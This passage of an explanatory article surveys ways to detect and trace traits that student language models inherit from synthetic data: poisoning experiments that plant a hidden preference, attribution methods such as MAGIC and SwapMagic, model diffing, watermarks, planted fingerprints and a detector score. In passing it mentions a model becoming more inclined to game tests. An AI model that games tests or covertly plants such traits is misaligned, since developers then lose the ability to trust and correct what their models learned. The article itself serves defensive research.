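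*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes averaging the weight changes from training on several datasets by the same teacher. If the teacher's trait is present in all of them, it remains in the average while the changes specific to each task cancel out. This assumes that the trait is more consistent than anything else the datasets teach. If the teacher's responses are always brief, for example, the effect of that brevity might mask a preference for Reagan.

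None of this identifies the documents that caused the behaviour. GradDiff can detect a weak signal because it pools many answers, but pooling discards the differences between them. Its labels also describe the data, which may not match what the student learns. For example, a student trained on text with British spelling may not develop a fondness for Britain.

Researchers can also start with a known trait and look for the documents responsible for it. One method, MAGIC, follows each example's effect through the training run, which comes closer to actual retraining but takes more compute. Rosser and colleagues also developed a version called SwapMagic. According to Barlark, they used each method to choose 1% of the poisoned answers and replaced them with clean answers to the same prompts.

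| What chose the answers to replace | How often the student named the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| Chance | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

One percent of the 4,000 poisoned answers is just 40. The large drop doesn't show that those 40 answers caused half of the preference, because each replacement also added a clean answer. In the reverse experiment, where poisoned answers replaced half of a clean dataset, SwapMagic's choices produced a rate of 66% and random choices produced 0%. So answers that look equally harmless can differ greatly in their effect.

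Rosser and colleagues consider Phantom Transfer an unusually favourable test, according to Barlark, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

### Comparing a model before and after training

In *model diffing*, a researcher looks for changes inside the model by running the original and trained versions on the same text and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that the difference can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to it. When they added the difference back into the activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

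These traces largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, so the method may work less well on a commercial model trained on many things at once. The method also only compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In the factorial example, it might show that the model had become more inclined to game tests, but the generator and the reward would explain that change equally well.

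### Provenance records, watermarks and detectors

Many of these investigations are easier if the developer has saved, for each example, the version of the model that wrote it, the full prompt, the sampling settings, whether the filter accepted it, and the rejected answers. The developer can then calculate how the prompt and the filter changed a feature's frequency, or replace the answers that came from one source. But these records show only where a text came from, and the history of a model bought from outside may be unavailable.

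When there are no records, a watermark can sometimes show that one model trained on another's output. In a common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the generator slightly favours one half. A student trained on the text picks up some of this preference. If the student chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, the excess reaches four standard errors after about 40,000 tokens of its writing. In 2024 Sander and colleagues detected this kind of preference in students whose weights they could inspect, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The test can't show that a particular trait came from the watermarked text.

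A dataset's owner can also plant a secret prompt and response. Altered training texts teach a model the response without containing any of its phrases, and the owner later checks whether the prompt produces that response.

Detectors are for text that nobody marked. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole body of text on its variety of words, its share of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. If f is the list of these measurements, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in older human writing, the score is

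s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

The score measures how far a text is from normal human text, allowing for correlations between the measurements. In small English-language tests, it ranked texts by how contaminated they were, even when the contamination came from unfamiliar model families. A simple threshold flagged clean text about four times as often as intended, but more careful calibration largely fixed this. Fine-tuning on the contaminated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy at this scale, so a high score alone doesn't predict damage.

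Knowing who wrote the training data may not help trace a trait that came from how the data was selected. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model. They estimated how each number would affect the model's stated favourite animal, then changed that preference by leaving certain numbers out of the training loss. The effective numbers varied between models, and even between random seeds of the same training recipe, so a list of suspect numbers from one model would be of little use for another. A record of this data would need to include which tokens were left out of the loss.
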